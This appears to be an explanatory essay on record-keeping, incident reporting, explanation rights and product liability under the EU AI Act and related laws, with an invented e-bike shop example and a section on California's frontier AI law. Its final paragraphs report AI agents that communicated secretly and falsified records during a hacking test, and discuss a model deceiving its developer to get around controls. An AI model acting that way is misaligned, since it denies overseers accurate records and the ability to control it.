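The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for purposes listed in Annex III (such as hiring and credit scoring) or as safety-relevant parts of products listed in Annex I (such as medical devices). A customer-service chatbot like Air Canada's is normally in neither group. Under the Act, its provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine but does not have to keep logs.

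Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts its name on a system, and the deployer is an organization that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant, perhaps with the help of a draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

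Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a legal dispute. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the conversation, and the only record of the chatbot's answer that Rivers mentions is Moffatt's own screenshot.

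Article 13 of the Act requires providers to give deployers instructions. Where relevant, these must describe features that help explain the system's output, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer cannot interpret an entry such as "rule 7: 0.61" without an explanation of rule 7.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must then help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help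 includes information on known failure modes and access for testing, and adds fines for breaking these rules. However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will probably say this in their terms.

The Omnibus also postponed most of the duties:

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Logging, information for deployers, written agreements with suppliers | December 2, 2027 for Annex III; August 2, 2028 for Annex I |
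| Serious-incident reports and the right to an explanation | August 2, 2026 on paper |
| Incident reports by providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |

The second row is marked "on paper" because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so the requirements for reports and explanations seem unenforceable before then. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to log anything.

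### Reporting before the cause is certain

The definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance, includes malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

*Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days. The limit is shorter for deaths and for critical infrastructure. GM delayed its recall partly because its staff wanted to find the complete root cause first, and the "reasonable likelihood" standard leaves providers less room for that excuse.

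After the report, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for software because a well-meant fix can destroy the version that investigators need to rerun.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets out. The Commission's draft guidance would treat a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

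The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. The office can order companies to explain their AI systems, give it access and retain data, and it can question staff during an inspection. But it has these powers only over systems built by the same company or group that makes the model, and over systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise companies that combine parts from different suppliers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also includes an exemption for systems and models that serve only scientific research and development. That exemption might have put the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack outside the office's powers.

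### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

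This could fall well short of a faithful account. Suppose a lender writes, "Our system scored your application 31, and we reject scores below 40." That describes the system's role, but the applicant still doesn't know why the score was 31. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer organization, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. The lender's letter would not meet that standard.

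Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on the algorithmic society, argues that the article may have limited effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar right. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened that GDPR right in 2025, in an Austrian case where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that did this honestly would give something close to a faithful account as defined here, but the right covers only fully automated decisions about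 a person.

### Strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. This is roughly the strict liability that Nissenbaum recommended 30 years earlier. Companies can't exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

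A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test applies to the whole product, so someone harmed by an interaction between parts doesn't have to identify the faulty one. The manufacturer that put the parts together is liable for defective components as well. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective, unless the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

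If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, and to present it in an understandable form. The directive then helps the claimant in several ways:

- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
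- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The defendant needs evidence to rebut each presumption, so a company that kept no trace may be unable to defend itself. But the first presumption might not apply if the trace never existed, because the defendant had nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which requires more evidence.

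The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's. A passenger in Europe who got the same bad advice would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### One shop and three companies

An online shop that sells electric bicycles launches two AI systems under its own name in January 2028. One answers questions about products and the other decides whether customers can pay in installments. Both use a model from a large provider. A small vendor's filter sits between the model and the shop, so the shop receives only the filtered text. As in the refund example, the shop has instructed the vendor to delete any sentence that the retrieved page does not support. (The shop, its suppliers and what follows are invented.)

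A customer asks to pay for a refurbished bicycle in installments. The system rejects the request, so she pays in full. She then asks the other system whether she can use her old charger. It retrieves the page on new bicycles, which states that the chargers are interchangeable. The model adds a warning that a refurbished bicycle may have a different battery, but the filter deletes it. The battery catches fire, burns the customer's hand and destroys her kitchen table.

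| Who | What they probably have about the charger answer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The question, the retrieved page and the full reply with the warning | The deletion and the fire |
| Filter vendor | The reply, the page and the deletion | The question and the fire |
| Shop | The question, the page, the shortened answer and the complaint | The deleted warning |
| Customer | A screenshot and a burnt battery | Everything inside the system |

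The model provider and the filter vendor may soon delete their copies, depending on their contracts and privacy policies. If the three companies combined their records, they could work out in minutes what happened. The AI Act doesn't require them to do so, because a system that answers product questions is not high-risk. For the same reason, the Act doesn't require the shop to report the fire. The model provider might have to report serious incidents if its model is among the most capable, but it doesn't know about the fire, and its model gave the right warning.

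The customer can sue under the Product Liability Directive. She should sue all three companies, because each has to disclose only what it has, and the deleted warning is in the suppliers' records. The model provider will probably not be liable, since its part worked. The filter vendor can argue that it followed the shop's instructions. The shop chose the rule and combined the parts, so it may have to compensate her for the injury and the table.

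But she could lose on a preliminary question, whether bad advice makes software defective. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In an earlier case, a reader suffered a reaction after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The customer could reply that her complaint concerns a program that deletes safety warnings, not text. The directive does not seem to settle this, and courts will probably have to decide.

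The refused installments fall under different rules, because assessing creditworthiness is an Annex III purpose. The shop is both provider and deployer of that system, so it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and have written agreements with its suppliers. It must also give the customer an explanation, under the GDPR if no human took part in the decision and otherwise under Article 86. If the refusal was unlawful discrimination, the shop must report it as a serious incident. But the directive gives her no compensation, because the refusal caused no injury and no damage to property or data.

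| | The burnt hand | The refused installments |
|---|---|---|
| Logs under the AI Act | Not required | At least six months |
| Incident report by the shop | Not required | Required if the refusal broke laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Explanation on request | No right under these rules | Yes, from the shop |
| Evidence through the new directive | Yes, if her claim is plausible | No |
| Compensation under the directive | Yes, if the software counts as defective | No |

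The customer thus has a right to an explanation of the refusal, but for the fire she can get at most evidence and compensation. If the shop had built both functions into one system, the whole system would probably have counted as high-risk, and the shop might have had to log the answer about the charger and report the fire. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such functions in separate systems.

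### Cost, secrets, privacy and empty logs

The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because of cost. According to the Omnibus recitals, late standards and slow national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. Storage is a small part of the cost. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and each trace takes up 20 kilobytes, six months of traces take up about 36 gigabytes, which costs roughly a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. The main expense is the staff time needed to decide what to record, protect it and find it again. A large company can afford that more easily than a small filter vendor, so simple standard formats would help small firms most.

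Trade secrets can justify restricting who reads the evidence, but seldom justify withholding it from a court. Under the directive, judges must consider trade secrets when deciding what must be disclosed, and can order measures to keep the information confidential. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice required a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The shop's customer can learn that the filter deleted a warning without seeing the model's weights or the filter's source code.

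Privacy is a more difficult objection. Moffatt wrote to the chatbot about a death in the family on the day it happened, and many people would not want a company to keep such a conversation for years. Yet under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore destroy evidence for a legitimate claim. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations early and preserve the full trace as soon as a customer complains, although this wouldn't help people who discover the harm after their conversation has been deleted. The shop would also have to pass the complaint at once to its suppliers, which hold the records it lacks.

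A company can also keep records that satisfy an auditor but don't show why a system failed. Article 12 does not require most systems to record the text that passes between components. The credit system's log might list the time, the score and the words "filter applied" for each request without showing what the filter removed. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

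Auditors could test for this by picking a few old decisions and asking the company to replay them with one input changed. If the company can't, its logs are not much use for finding causes, however complete they look. This would take more work than checking that the files exist, but auditors would need only a small sample.

### California's narrower duty

The closest American counterpart to the European reporting rules is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes the shop and the filter vendor. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.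 The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's law requires much less explanation than the European rules for high-risk systems. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the developer does not have to identify a cause. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must also report possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

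A short report is quick to write in an emergency, but the law defines an incident narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

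It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. No injuries are known, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. But the agents communicated secretly and falsified some records during a test of hacking skills that was not meant to provoke deception. The duty to report would then depend on whether their behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.
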